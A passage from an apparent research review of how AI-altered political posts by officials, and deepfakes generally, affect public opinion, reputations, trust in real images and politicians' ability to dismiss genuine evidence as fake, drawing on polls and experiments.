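The February poll covered 40 things a president might do, including using the military to end domestic protests and refusing to obey the Supreme Court. Posting AI-altered content about real events tied with withholding disaster aid for political reasons and banning library books for the highest share of "unacceptable" answers, at 74%. Only 10% called posting AI-altered content acceptable. YouGov interviewed respondents less than three weeks after the White House posted the Levy Armstrong picture, so some may have had it in mind, but the question didn't mention it.

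Republicans objected more to the general practice than to any of the three videos. They may have been sensibly distinguishing between altering a record of a real event and posting an absurd fantasy, or they may have been more lenient when asked about Trump's own posts than about "a U.S. president", or both. The polls cannot separate these explanations. A pollster could test them by asking some Republicans about a cartoon from a Democratic president and others about a realistic altered photograph from Trump.

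Whether people found the fighter-jet video funny also varied by party. Only 21% of all respondents called it funny, while 52% called it disturbing and 51% offensive, so the joke did little to reassure most of them. Among Republicans, "funny" was the most common description, at 43%, and 42% approved of the post. It is hard to know whether finding the video funny led Republicans to approve of it or the reverse.

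Henry's contrast between people who live online and their grandparents has limited support. Among adults under 30, 13% called AI-altered posts about real events acceptable and 75% called them unacceptable, compared with 9% and 79% of those over 65. Young people may well be better at spotting a meme, but they don't seem much more accepting of a president posting one that alters a real event.

The October poll also offers only weak evidence on whether exposure makes people less sensitive, because party influences both what people see and how they react. Half of Democrats had already seen the fighter-jet video, compared with 30% of Republicans, and Democrats disapproved of it far more, so seeing it had evidently not made them indifferent. A better test would compare Democrats who had seen many official posts with Democrats who had seen few.

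Fewer people also see these posts than the coverage might suggest. Only 15% of adults had seen the Obama video and 18% the Gaza one before YouGov showed it to them, and 22% followed Trump on any social media platform. Many people hear about a post from news reports, often together with criticism of it, which may help to keep alarm high.

### Has alarm changed over time?

General worry about AI in politics has remained high while official posts have become more common. In the October 2025 poll, 73% of Americans were very concerned about AI spreading misleading deepfakes. In January 2026, PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026) found that 64% believed false or misleading AI-generated information contributes a lot to violence. A March Marist poll, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), found that 85% expected AI-generated political content to spread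 misinformation about the midterm elections. By the summer, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that only 22% thought AI would make it easier to know what information about the government is true.

These figures make widespread indifference unlikely, but they cannot show a trend because each pollster asked about something different. People can also expect AI to spread misinformation without being upset about it. Someone who has given up on political media altogether, for example, might answer "yes" to the Marist question without feeling much alarm.

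The polls that did repeat a question mostly asked about AI in general. Between March and September 2026, the share of Americans who said Trump was handling AI poorly rose seven points to 57%, according to UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026). The number of AI posts he made jumped in May, but the poll doesn't show that this caused the rise. "Handling AI" could as easily mean jobs, regulation or data centres, which 65% of respondents opposed having in their own community.

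Other measures moved differently. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, not significantly different from the previous September. Gallup and Bentley University found that people had become less positive about AI as they became more familiar with it. This is evidence against the idea that familiarity leads to acceptance, though knowing AI from work or a chatbot is different from seeing it on a president's account. Pessimists about AI outnumbered optimists by two to one in May, according to YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* (2026).

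There is one hint that Republicans have become less alarmed about AI. In the control groups of Jungherr and colleagues' third study, from June 2024, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats wanted to halt AI development. By May 2026, Democrats were more hostile than Republicans. In a Siena/New York Times poll cited by FiftyPlusOne, 42% of Democrats called AI "mostly bad", compared with 27% of Republicans. Republicans may have followed the lead of a president who embraces the technology. If so, his posts are one possible cause, and his support for the AI industry is another. The comparison is also shaky because the questions differed and the 2024 samples were not designed to represent each party.

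Political professionals might become more accepting even if the public does not. In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 20% of Republican consultants thought it ethical to make a whole campaign ad with AI without telling viewers, compared with 11% of Democratic ones. FiftyPlusOne suggests that Trump's example may have made Republican candidates feel freer to use AI, much as Ramesh Srinivasan predicted. But one survey cannot show that consultants' views have changed, and most of the Republican consultants did not call the undisclosed ad ethical.

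Europe offers a rough comparison. heise online's *Europeans* reports a spring 2025 Vodafone Institute survey of 12,086 voters in 12 countries, in which respondents regarded AI as a major threat to elections and to trust in political institutions. The survey took place during the first months of Trump's second term, when his account had posted relatively little synthetic media. Official posts are therefore not needed to explain high alarm in the United States.

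None of these trends can be tied to what officials post. That would require asking the same people the same questions repeatedly and recording which posts they had seen. Farooq, van den Hoogen and colleagues (2025) used a similar design for the 2024 European elections in *Generative AI Generating Concerns*. They surveyed a panel of 2,929 citizens in three waves about their concerns and the AI-generated disinformation they thought they had encountered. With a comparable American panel that ran through May 2026, researchers could have compared people who saw the burst of official posts with people who did not.

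### Can a fake do harm if nobody believes it?

Experiments on hostile deepfakes give reason to doubt another assumption of the meme defence, that a fabrication is harmless as long as people know it is one. Weikmann et al., in *Beyond Credibility*, distinguish between whether a misleading image seems credible and whether it changes what people believe. A politician's reputation can suffer without much change in either.

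Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested this in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). In a 2021 experiment, they surveyed over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), participants watched either a genuine political speech or a manipulated one. The American fake made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, appear to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

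Participants in both countries found the fakes far less believable than the real speeches, but they still thought less of the politician afterwards. Opinions fell most among people who had initially supported the politician, while those who already disliked the politician had little room to lower their ratings. Americans who saw the video twice rated Pelosi even lower, but did not find the clip any more believable. The fakes did not persuade people to adopt the views expressed in them. Americans, for example, did not start to support the Capitol riot.

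When most viewers doubt a fake, a drop in the politician's average rating doesn't prove that the doubters changed their minds. If one viewer in five believes the fake and lowers their rating by two points out of ten, while the other four ignore it, the average still falls by 0.4 points.

Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check immediately after the video. It made them believe the clip even less, but it did not repair the politician's reputation. This suggests that the harm did not come mainly from people who believed the fake, since the fact-check should then have undone some of it. But the fact-check also repeated the false claims, which could have done some damage of its own.

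An earlier University of Amsterdam experiment, *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), points the same way. It showed 1,187 people in the same two countries deepfakes of a prominent Democrat, some with plausible content and some with implausible. Viewers found the plausible deepfakes much more credible, but the implausible ones did more harm to the politician's standing. Implausible statements are often more shocking, and the shock may have hurt the politician despite viewers' doubts, so the result doesn't mean that disbelief makes a fake more damaging.

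Other studies suggest that these results don't always hold. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake videos suggesting sex, corruption or prejudice scandals on 2,085 people. The videos did substantial harm to reputations, while text-only fakes did not, and journalistic fact-checks reduced the damage. This may differ from Hameleers's result because a reporter can disprove a specific accusation of corruption, whereas a bizarre speech leaves an unpleasant impression that doesn't rest on any single fact. An Irish experiment covered in PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, however, presented false stories about two leading politicians as audio, video or text, and its results suggest that deepfakes can fool voters, but perhaps no better than text can.

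The harm in Hameleers's experiment also faded quickly, with most of the drop in the politicians' ratings gone by the end of the week. A single hostile fake may matter little in the long run, but an official account that posts several fakes a week could renew the damage before it fades, especially since repetition made the damage worse for Pelosi. This is an inference, because participants saw the fake at most a couple of times and it did not come from a government account.

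### Where parody differs

The fakes in these experiments were presented as genuine speeches, although their odd content and slightly unnatural voices gave many of them away. In a parody, the fabrication is part of the joke. Viewers of the video that put a sombrero on Hakeem Jeffries could hardly have thought he had worn one, and they may have judged Trump for posting it more than Jeffries for appearing in it. If so, parody would harm its target less than the fake Pelosi speech did, and might even win the target some sympathy.

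A joke can still contain an accusation. In the same video, Chuck Schumer appears to say that nobody likes Democrats. Viewers can know that he never said it and still think less of his party. The fake Pelosi speech shows that a target can be harmed even when viewers don't believe the fake, but it doesn't show whether laughter helps or hurts the target.

An experiment could test this by showing one group a fabricated clip that looks like a real recording and another group the same clip with obvious comic cues. Participants would rate both the target and the person who posted it, immediately and again a week later. If the comic version didn't damage ratings of the target, the meme defence would hold for that kind of post. If it damaged ratings of the target but not of the poster, officials would have an incentive to keep presenting fabrications as jokes.

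The joke defence is weaker for the Levy Armstrong picture. The only sign that it was a joke was the White House's use of the word "memes", which came after the post. The picture also altered a real photograph of a private citizen while her conduct was in dispute. Even people who know that she was not crying may remember her crying. The original photograph shows her actual expression, but Hameleers's results suggest that a correction can settle whether an image is real without fully undoing the impression it made.

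## Does exposure to synthetic media make people doubt real images?

A fake can hurt a politician's reputation even when viewers know it is fake. Whether it also makes people doubt genuine pictures is a separate question. Some researchers have shown people fakes, some have warned people that fakes exist, and others have asked people whether they suspected a particular image and compared those who did with those who did not. The results are easy to confuse, but someone can watch a fake without noticing, hear a warning without having seen a fake, or suspect a real photograph for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

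None of the experiments in this section showed people synthetic media from the account of a president, ministry or party, so any conclusions about officials are inferences.

### The first experiments

Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and disinformation*, tested how a large representative sample of the British population responded to a well-known deepfake in which the comedian Jordan Peele impersonates Barack Obama. Viewers were more likely to feel uncertain about the video than to be deceived by it, and those who felt uncertain tended to trust news on social media less.

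The evidence for the second finding, that uncertainty lowers trust in news on social media, is weaker. Experimenters can randomly assign videos but not uncertainty, and people who are easily unsure may already have distrusted what they read on social media. Vaccari and Chadwick also asked about trust in social media news in general, so a lower score does not mean that anyone rejected a genuine clip.

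*Deepfakes are here*, an article for general readers, describes a possible spiral in which fakes create uncertainty, which leads to distrust and then to cynicism, which makes people careless about what they share. *Effects of AI Disinformation Content Exposure on Political Cynicism* (Bruns, 2026), which surveyed about 1,200 US citizens before the 2024 election, is consistent with part of this. People who said they had encountered more AI-generated disinformation thought it was more widespread, and people who thought it was more widespread were more cynical about politics. But the survey measured everything at once, so the link may instead arise because cynical people are quicker to decide that something they saw was AI-generated.

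Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested how warnings about deepfakes affect belief in a specific video. In their first study, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Some people in each half also saw a message above the video saying that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. At the end of the survey, participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was fake.

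Without a warning, people could not distinguish the deepfake from the real recording, so seeing the deepfake did not in itself make them suspicious of it. Reading a short warning about fakes moved people who saw the deepfake 0.5 points towards calling it fake, and people who saw the real video 0.73 points. The difference could be chance, so the warning may not have made anyone worse at telling real from fake, but it clearly did not help.

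The second study used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, then a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew that he was a Republican, so the clip was likely to surprise them. The same warning raised the share who agreed that the clip was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%. Warned participants were also 14.1 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when asked whether Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

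These are the clearest results on how people come to doubt real political video, but the warning appeared directly above the clip, so viewers could reasonably have taken it as a comment on that clip. Outside the experiment, people are more likely to hear about deepfakes in a news report and see a politician's speech days later, and Ternovski and colleagues did not measure how quickly the effect fades. They also recruited convenience samples online in 2020, when political deepfakes were rare. Only 4.1% of Vaccari and Chadwick's participants had already seen the Obama video. Ternovski and colleagues thought that repeated exposure might weaken the reaction, but noted that heavier news coverage of deepfakes might strengthen it.

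### Warnings and harmless demonstrations

A soft fake comes with no warning and shows what the technology can do, usually for fun, so its effect might be closer to that of a cheerful demonstration. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues included such a demonstration in a November 2023 experiment with 897 Canadian adults, reported in *Echoes of Doubt* (2025).

One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fabricate a news story in which a court convicts Vladimir Putin of war crimes. Another group watched someone use the same tools to make a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes. A control group watched no video. Everyone then saw eight news items, each with a headline and an image, and said whether each event had really happened. Four items were genuine, and four were false and AI-made.

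The disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16%. Because people were calling about half of all items fake, that is an increase of roughly four percentage points. The increase applied to genuine news as well as false news, and people became no better at telling the two apart. Their d′ score, which measures that ability, was 0.14, compared with 0.12 in the control group, and both scores are close to guessing.

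The potato-car video raised the odds by 11%, which could easily be chance. This does not show that playful synthetic media is harmless. The two videos' effects did not differ significantly from each other, so the potato-car video may have had no effect or nearly the same effect as the disinformation video. Most viewers of the disinformation video said it scared them and that they didn't know "what to believe anymore", while most viewers of the potato-car video were unconcerned.

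Even the effect of the disinformation video is less certain than it looks. The analysis treated more than 7,000 ratings as separate observations, although each person gave eight, which can overstate the certainty of a result. When Tulin and colleagues calculated one score per person for the general tendency to answer "fake", the groups did not differ significantly.

In the experiment, people who were not already familiar with generative AI also had 33% higher odds of calling news fake. This may mean that people become less suspicious as they get used to synthetic media. But people who know the technology probably also differ from those who do not in age, education and many other ways, and the experiment did not make anyone more familiar with it over time.

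### How often people reject real pictures

More recent studies have found a lot of doubt among people who received no warning. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, 1,800 participants judged political images drawn at random from a pool of forty that had circulated on social media. The pool was balanced between authentic photographs and AI-generated images, and between images favouring Democrats and those favouring Republicans.

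Participants called 58.8% of the images AI-generated, although only half were. They correctly identified 81.8% of the AI images but mistook 35.9% of the real photographs for AI. They could still tell the two apart to a considerable degree, calling AI images AI-generated 46 percentage points more often than real ones.

Participants also often misjudged authentic images that conflicted with their political views, so a party's supporters are particularly at risk of dismissing a genuine photograph that embarrasses it. People who habitually look for and weigh evidence against their own views, a trait called actively open-minded thinking, judged both real and AI-generated images more accurately. Knowing about generative AI mainly helped people recognise the AI images, so teaching the public how the tools work may do little to stop them doubting real photographs.

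If people judged everyday images this way, they would reject many real ones. If 59 of every 1,000 images were fake, the proportion that the Canadian detector flagged, people would catch 48 fakes but also reject 337 real images. Only about one in eight of the images they called fake would be fake. People are probably less suspicious than this outside an experiment.

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, found that people were even less able to tell real images from fake ones. They gave 2,870 UK adults the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written largely by academics. Two of the four groups saw the original news agency photograph, with or without its credit. The other two saw a close match that the researchers had made with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, with or without an AI label. Readers chose whether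 to sign up for the site's newsletter and then said whether the picture was AI-generated.

| Picture with the article | Said it was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Without a credit or label, people called the real photograph AI slightly more often than they did the AI image. They showed no discernment, compared with 46 points in the American study. The choice of pictures probably explains much of this difference. The British readers judged an AI image that copied the composition and lighting of a real one, while the American participants saw images taken from social media, some of which were presumably easy to recognise as AI.

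Readers had to answer yes or no from memory, with no option to say they were unsure, so the 47.2% figure does not mean that nearly half of them distrusted the photograph as they read. If most had barely noticed the picture and were guessing, the result would be close to half in every group, as it was. When Ternovski and colleagues offered a neutral answer for the Romney clip, 45.9% of unwarned viewers chose it and 24.2% called the clip fake. Some of the apparent rise in doubt between 2020 and 2025 could therefore come from differences in how researchers asked the question.

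Neither of the recent studies shows that exposure to synthetic media caused the suspicion. Both measured suspicion only once, among people who had already been exposed to fakes and warnings about them for several years. Without a comparable group that had encountered neither, the studies can't show how much of the suspicion came from seeing fakes, hearing about them, or taking part in a study about AI.

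### What suspicion costs the publisher

The picture seems to have made little difference to whether readers signed up for the newsletter. Sign-up rates were between 36.5% and 39.3% in all four groups (see table), and the experiment was large enough to rule out average effects bigger than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points.

Readers' responses were much more strongly related to what they believed about the picture than to which picture they saw. Adena and colleagues report that believing the image was AI-generated cut demand for the newsletter and the perceived quality of the outlet by about 10 percentage points, even when the photograph was real. Which picture people had actually seen made no clear difference among those who believed it was AI-generated or among those who believed it was real.

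However, the researchers randomly assigned the pictures, but not readers' beliefs about them. Readers who disliked the article or already distrusted the media may have been more likely both to refuse the newsletter and to say afterwards that the picture was fake. Part of the 10-point gap between the two groups of readers may therefore have existed before anyone saw the picture.

Adena and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of belief by using the randomly assigned labels, which changed some people's minds about the picture. This analysis also suggested that believing an image is AI-generated lowers the perceived quality of the outlet, but the estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to be informative. The analysis assumes that a label affects opinions of the outlet only by changing what readers think of the image, but at least one participant took the AI label under the picture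 to mean that AI had written the whole article.

Campaigning organisations face a similar risk. *Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages* reports two preregistered experiments in which 890 German-speaking participants saw posts from fictional non-governmental organisations. The posts contained real photographs, labelled AI images or unlabelled AI images. Participants in the first experiment, who were mostly young and highly educated, were good at recognising the AI images. The second experiment used quotas to get a more typical sample, and its participants struggled to recognise AI images without a label.

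Labels made the AI images easier to recognise, but they could also make the message and the NGO less credible to people far from the political centre. People objected no more to synthetic images that seemed to document a real event than to ones that were plainly illustrations. The meme defence of official posts relies on people distinguishing jokes from evidence, and this result suggests they may not. However, the posts came from unknown charities, and an audience that knows a president's humour may well treat jokes and evidence differently.

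The spillover in these experiments went from an image to the message and the organisation that posted it. Damage to authentic evidence would instead involve people doubting real photographs from other sources. Labels could also have that wider effect by changing how people judge unlabelled images, a possibility that *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, examines directly.

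Synthetic images may also distract people from an event without making them believe that it did not happen. Bond's *Artificial authenticity* (2026) describes University of East Anglia research on 171 AI-generated images used in campaigns by 17 major NGOs, including Amnesty International and the World Wildlife Fund, and on more than 400 public comments about the images. Fewer than one in five comments engaged with the humanitarian issue. The rest debated whether the images were real or criticised their technical quality. People who comment are not typical of everyone who sees a post, and the figure would be more informative if compared with comments under real photographs.

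### How trust can fall while reading rises

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large and well-regarded German newspaper. The experiment measured what readers said about their trust in news and what they went on to read. It found that when people trusted pictures less, they read more of the news that relies on them.

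Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two short quizzes that the newspaper offered by email and through a pop-up on its website. The treatment group saw three pairs of pictures and tried to identify which ones were AI-generated. The control group saw only real pictures and tried to name the countries they came from. The treatment group got 28% of the answers right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, while the control group got 88% right.

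The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in every outlet and platform in the survey. The fall in trust was small. The control group's average trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung was 2.91 on a scale that went up to 3, and the quiz lowered it by about 0.02. The quiz had no measurable effect on how much people said they would pay for news.

The researchers also tracked about 6,000 participants' activity on the newspaper's website. Campante and colleagues presented figures in July 2026 showing that people who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5% more visits over the next three days than the control group, or about one extra visit for every three readers. The difference shrank over the following weeks, but the effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, the treatment group's retention rate was 1.1 percentage points higher, or about a third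 fewer cancellations.

People can trust a source less and still read it more, because trust reflects how reliable they think the source is, while reading depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Suppose a reader thinks that 99% of the pictures in a newspaper and 90% of those on social media are genuine. After taking the quiz, the reader lowers these estimates to 97% and 75%. The reader now trusts both sources less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 9 percentage points to 22, so it makes sense to read it more.

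Campante and colleagues formalise this by treating each outlet's news as a signal with random error. Readers prefer outlets with less error. AI adds error to every outlet's news, but a trustworthy outlet can remove some of the added error, for example by checking pictures before it prints them. If it removes enough, demand for it rises even as trust in it falls. If it cannot check pictures any better than its competitors, the model predicts that it will lose readers.

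Visits may also have increased because the newspaper ran the quiz and readers gave it credit for taking the problem seriously. The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. Readers did not click on more articles about AI afterwards, and they did not visit more sports pages, as they might have if they had come back just because they enjoyed the quiz. The increase was also concentrated among people who found the quiz difficult, but the researchers could not assign difficulty at random, so these people may have differed in other ways.

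The result may not extend to people without a news source they trust. Almost all the participants already paid for the paper and gave it close to the highest possible rating. Only heavy readers visited more often than before. Someone who gets most of their news from social media could take the same quiz, lose some trust in everything, and have no better source to turn to.

The quiz's effect on stated attitudes may also have been temporary. A further survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any of the outlets. The team lists this among its longer-run results, but differences between the samples could also explain the lack of effect.

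The quiz showed people AI images and also revealed how hard they are to recognise, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante et al., 2025) registers a plan for a larger trial, which would divide about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers into three groups in September 2025. One group would receive an article and quiz that teach readers how to spot deepfake videos, another would receive a link to an unrelated article, and the third would receive no email. The trial tracks reading and subscriptions but does not list trust among its outcomes, so it will not show whether the lesson makes readers doubt real video.

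### How far this applies to official posts

There is better evidence that warnings cause doubt than that fakes do. In Ternovski and colleagues' study, unwarned viewers were no more suspicious of the deepfake than of the real recording. A convincing fake that nobody exposes gives viewers no reason to become suspicious. Most viewers can see that official soft fakes are artificial, though, so the fakes themselves might remind people what AI can do. The study of the potato-car video comes closest to testing this, but its result was inconclusive.

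Another difference is that participants in these experiments watched one clip or took one quiz, whereas some people see AI posts from official accounts every week. The sender also matters. Adena and colleagues' readers and the German-speaking participants judged a publisher by its use of AI, which suggests that an official account might lose some of its own credibility without affecting anyone else's. A president's supporters might not trust the account any less.

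Many people hear about official posts through news coverage, which may increase doubt more than the posts themselves do. Ternovski and colleagues tested warnings similar to a news report that uses the president's latest AI video to say that nobody can believe their eyes any more. Such coverage could make people doubt real footage even if they never saw the post.

Journalists can still report on official fakes. Ternovski and colleagues tested one alarming message and cautioned against assuming that all information about deepfakes has the same effect. Reporting that the White House altered a particular photograph, and printing the original beside it, gives readers a reason to doubt the altered picture and believe the original, whereas a general warning gives them a reason to doubt both.

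## Do politicians gain by calling real evidence fake?

A general warning about deepfakes can make people doubt whatever clip appears below it. A politician who calls one recording fake is trying to direct that doubt at the evidence that hurts them most. To test whether this helps the politician, researchers show people a real scandal and vary what the politician says about it.

*Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports the first such tests, five preregistered online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant was shown a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Of the participants, 11,820 read about the scandal and 3,467 watched a clip of about ten seconds. The researchers wrote the text versions from transcripts of the clips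 so that both groups got the same words, and cropped out news banners to leave few clues about which outlet had reported them.

Participants then read a response that the researchers had written and attributed to the politician or, in most of the studies, saw no response, which represented a politician keeping quiet and hoping the story would pass. Everyone then rated, on five-point scales, whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and these answers were combined into one support score. The researchers also asked whether people believed the story and trusted the media.

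### Two ways to deny a scandal

The false denials followed two strategies that real politicians use. In "informational uncertainty", the politician says that nobody can be sure of anything any more. Williamson's policy brief on the experiments, *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, gives an example: "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". In "oppositional rallying", the politician accuses enemies of inventing the story and tells supporters to remember who is on their side.

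Both strategies worked broadly when the scandal was presented in text, although Schiff and colleagues had expected them to work on different people. They expected informational uncertainty to appeal to independents, who want to be accurate but can't check the story, and oppositional rallying to appeal to members of the politician's own party, who are looking for a reason to stay loyal. But oppositional rallying raised support by 0.17 standard deviations in the opposing party, as well as by 0.28 in the politician's own party, and informational uncertainty worked no better on independents than on the politician's own side.

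Two of the experiments, in February 2021 and November 2022, used both text and video. The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, compared with when the politician said nothing. Researchers in political psychology usually call an effect of 0.1 small and one of 0.2 medium.

| | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
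| Oppositional rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In pooled results from the four experiments that compared a text denial with silence, claims of informational uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and oppositional rallying raised it by 0.21. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. In 2022, the share who would not support the politician was 58% with no response and about 49% with a false denial.

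These are large effects for one short statement, but they may overstate how many votes a denial would win. Members of the opposing party mostly moved from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" when asked if they would support the politician, and someone who dislikes a candidate a little less will usually still vote for the opponent. The denial also came straight after the scandal, and no journalist or rival answered it.

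### Why video was harder to deny

Only one of the four tests on video showed a clear gain for the politician. In the 2021 experiment, both strategies worked significantly worse on video than on text. Schiff and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to trust video.

Part of the gap may come from the wording of the denials. A politician responding to text only had to say that the story was false, while one responding to video had to say that the clip was a deepfake, which implies that somebody went to the trouble of making it. People may have found that harder to believe, whatever they thought of the footage.

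The video results also don't rule out a small effect. With roughly 420 people in each video group, the 2021 experiment was more likely to miss a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations than to detect it. The results are good evidence that denying a video helped politicians less than denying a written report, but weaker evidence that it didn't help at all.

Oppositional rallying did work on video in November 2022, which may reflect a change since the earlier experiment. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, Schiff and colleagues suggested that false deepfake claims might become more effective as the public learns about the technology. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. But if awareness were the main reason, appeals to informational uncertainty should have improved at least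 as much, because they rely on people knowing that anything could be fake, and they still had no clear effect on video.

Another possible explanation is that the 2022 experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when people may have been more willing to defend their side. The participants also came from a different survey platform and may have watched the clips more carefully. The positive result could also be due to chance, since it was the only one out of four.

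### Gaining support without being believed

In three of the experiments, support for the politician generally rose after a false denial, but belief in the scandal did not change significantly. This is unexpected because a false denial is supposed to work by making people doubt the evidence. One possible explanation is that participants were asked whether they believed "the story about the politician", which some may have taken to mean the politician's own version.

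In the last experiment, Schiff and colleagues quoted the offensive remark and asked whether the politician really said it. This time belief fell, from 44% among people who saw no response to 36% among those who saw the informational uncertainty response and 35% among those who saw oppositional rallying. The share who were unsure rose by about five points with informational uncertainty and seven with oppositional rallying, while the share who thought the politician had not said it rose by only two or three. All these participants read about the scandal in text, so the result does not show that a denial would have the same effect on belief in a video.

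Politicians who call a real recording fake might gain support even from people who don't believe them. They may look strong for fighting back, or seem to share voters' dislike of the mainstream media. If so, better evidence that the recording is genuine would remove only some of the benefit.

Another of the experiments, with 2,996 people in October 2021, tested whether politicians gain more support by blaming misinformation (an informational uncertainty claim) than by simply lying. Everyone read about a scandal, followed by an informational uncertainty claim, a plain denial that did not mention misinformation, or an apology. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the informational uncertainty claim than after the apology. It was 0.05 higher after the plain denial than after the apology, but that difference could be chance, as could the difference between the two kinds of denial.

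This matters for official AI posts because they could add to the liar's dividend only by making a false denial work better than it otherwise would. The October 2021 result leaves open whether fear of fakes gives liars much advantage beyond what they already had. But Schiff and colleagues point out that widespread awareness of misinformation may also have made plain denials more effective, which the experiment could not test.

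Belief again changed much more than support. People who read the politician's claim that the story was misinformation believed the scandal 0.33 standard deviations less than those who read an apology, because a politician who apologizes admits that the story is true. Yet their support for the politician was only 0.10 standard deviations higher.

### Trust in the media, and fact-checks

If each false denial also lowered trust in the media, it would make the next one easier to believe. Schiff and colleagues expected trust to fall but found no significant effect in any of the four experiments that compared a denial with silence. For the text scandals, each experiment was precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.17 standard deviations. Only 23% to 33% of people who saw no denial said they trusted the media, so trust may have had little room to fall. The experiments also tested the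 effect of a single denial, not of repeated denials over years.

Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false denial than after an apology. The apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporting was right.

The researchers also tested a fact-check in spring 2021. Some participants read an informational uncertainty claim about a text scandal, followed by a statement rejecting the claim, and the politician's gain fell to almost nothing. This is encouraging, but the gain without the fact-check was only 0.08 standard deviations in that experiment and barely distinguishable from zero. A fact-check would have to offset larger gains, of around 0.2, in the other experiments.

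### A much larger effect in Germany

In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) thought it premature to conclude that video is hard to deny. In early 2024, they showed German participants a genuine clip of an American state legislator slurring their words during a speech. The legislator was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, or Robin Comey, a Connecticut Democrat. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake, using the informational uncertainty strategy, or apologised.

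The researchers recruited 226 people through social media and a survey-sharing site, and excluded 44 for careless answers. The remaining 182 had an average age of about 30, and most were students. The table gives their average ratings. Higher numbers mean a better rating as a leader, a stronger belief that the clip was manipulated, and more trust in the media.

| | Deepfake claim | Apology |
|---|---|---|
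| Leadership ability, Phelan (1–7) | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, Comey (1–7) | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Clip was manipulated, Phelan (1–7) | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Clip was manipulated, Comey (1–7) | 4.12 | 3.32 |
| Trust in media, Phelan (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.15 |
| Trust in media, Comey (1–5) | 2.94 | 2.94 |

Politicians who called the clip a deepfake got an average leadership rating of about 4.2, compared with 3.0 for those who apologised. The gap is about one standard deviation, roughly five times as large as the text effects in the American experiments. Calling the clip a deepfake also clearly increased belief that it was manipulated, but the small differences in media trust could be due to chance.

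The claim left many people unsure rather than convinced. A rating of 4 meant "undecided", and viewers of Comey's clip averaged 4.12 after reading that it was a deepfake. Phelan's clip averaged 4.09 even among people who had just read his apology for it. This is odd, since a politician would be unlikely to apologise for a fabricated video. Participants read a definition of deepfakes before answering, so the question itself may have prompted some of the doubt.

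People who thought the clip was manipulated also tended to trust the media less, though the distrust may have come first.

### How much of the gap is the cost of apologising?

The American video tests compared claiming that a video is a deepfake with saying nothing, but Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologising. They reasoned that before deepfakes existed, a politician caught on camera could not plausibly deny what the recording showed and would usually have apologised. Their experiment therefore estimates how much such a politician gains from being able to call the video fake, but it does not show whether doing so works better than saying nothing.

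We can't tell from the published ratings how much the deepfake claim helped the politician and how much the apology hurt, because no third group saw the clip without a response. If such a group had rated the politician 4.0 for leadership, the claim would have raised the rating by 0.2 points and the apology would have lowered it by a full point. With a rating of 3.2 from that group, the gain from the claim would have been a full point and the loss from the apology only 0.2.

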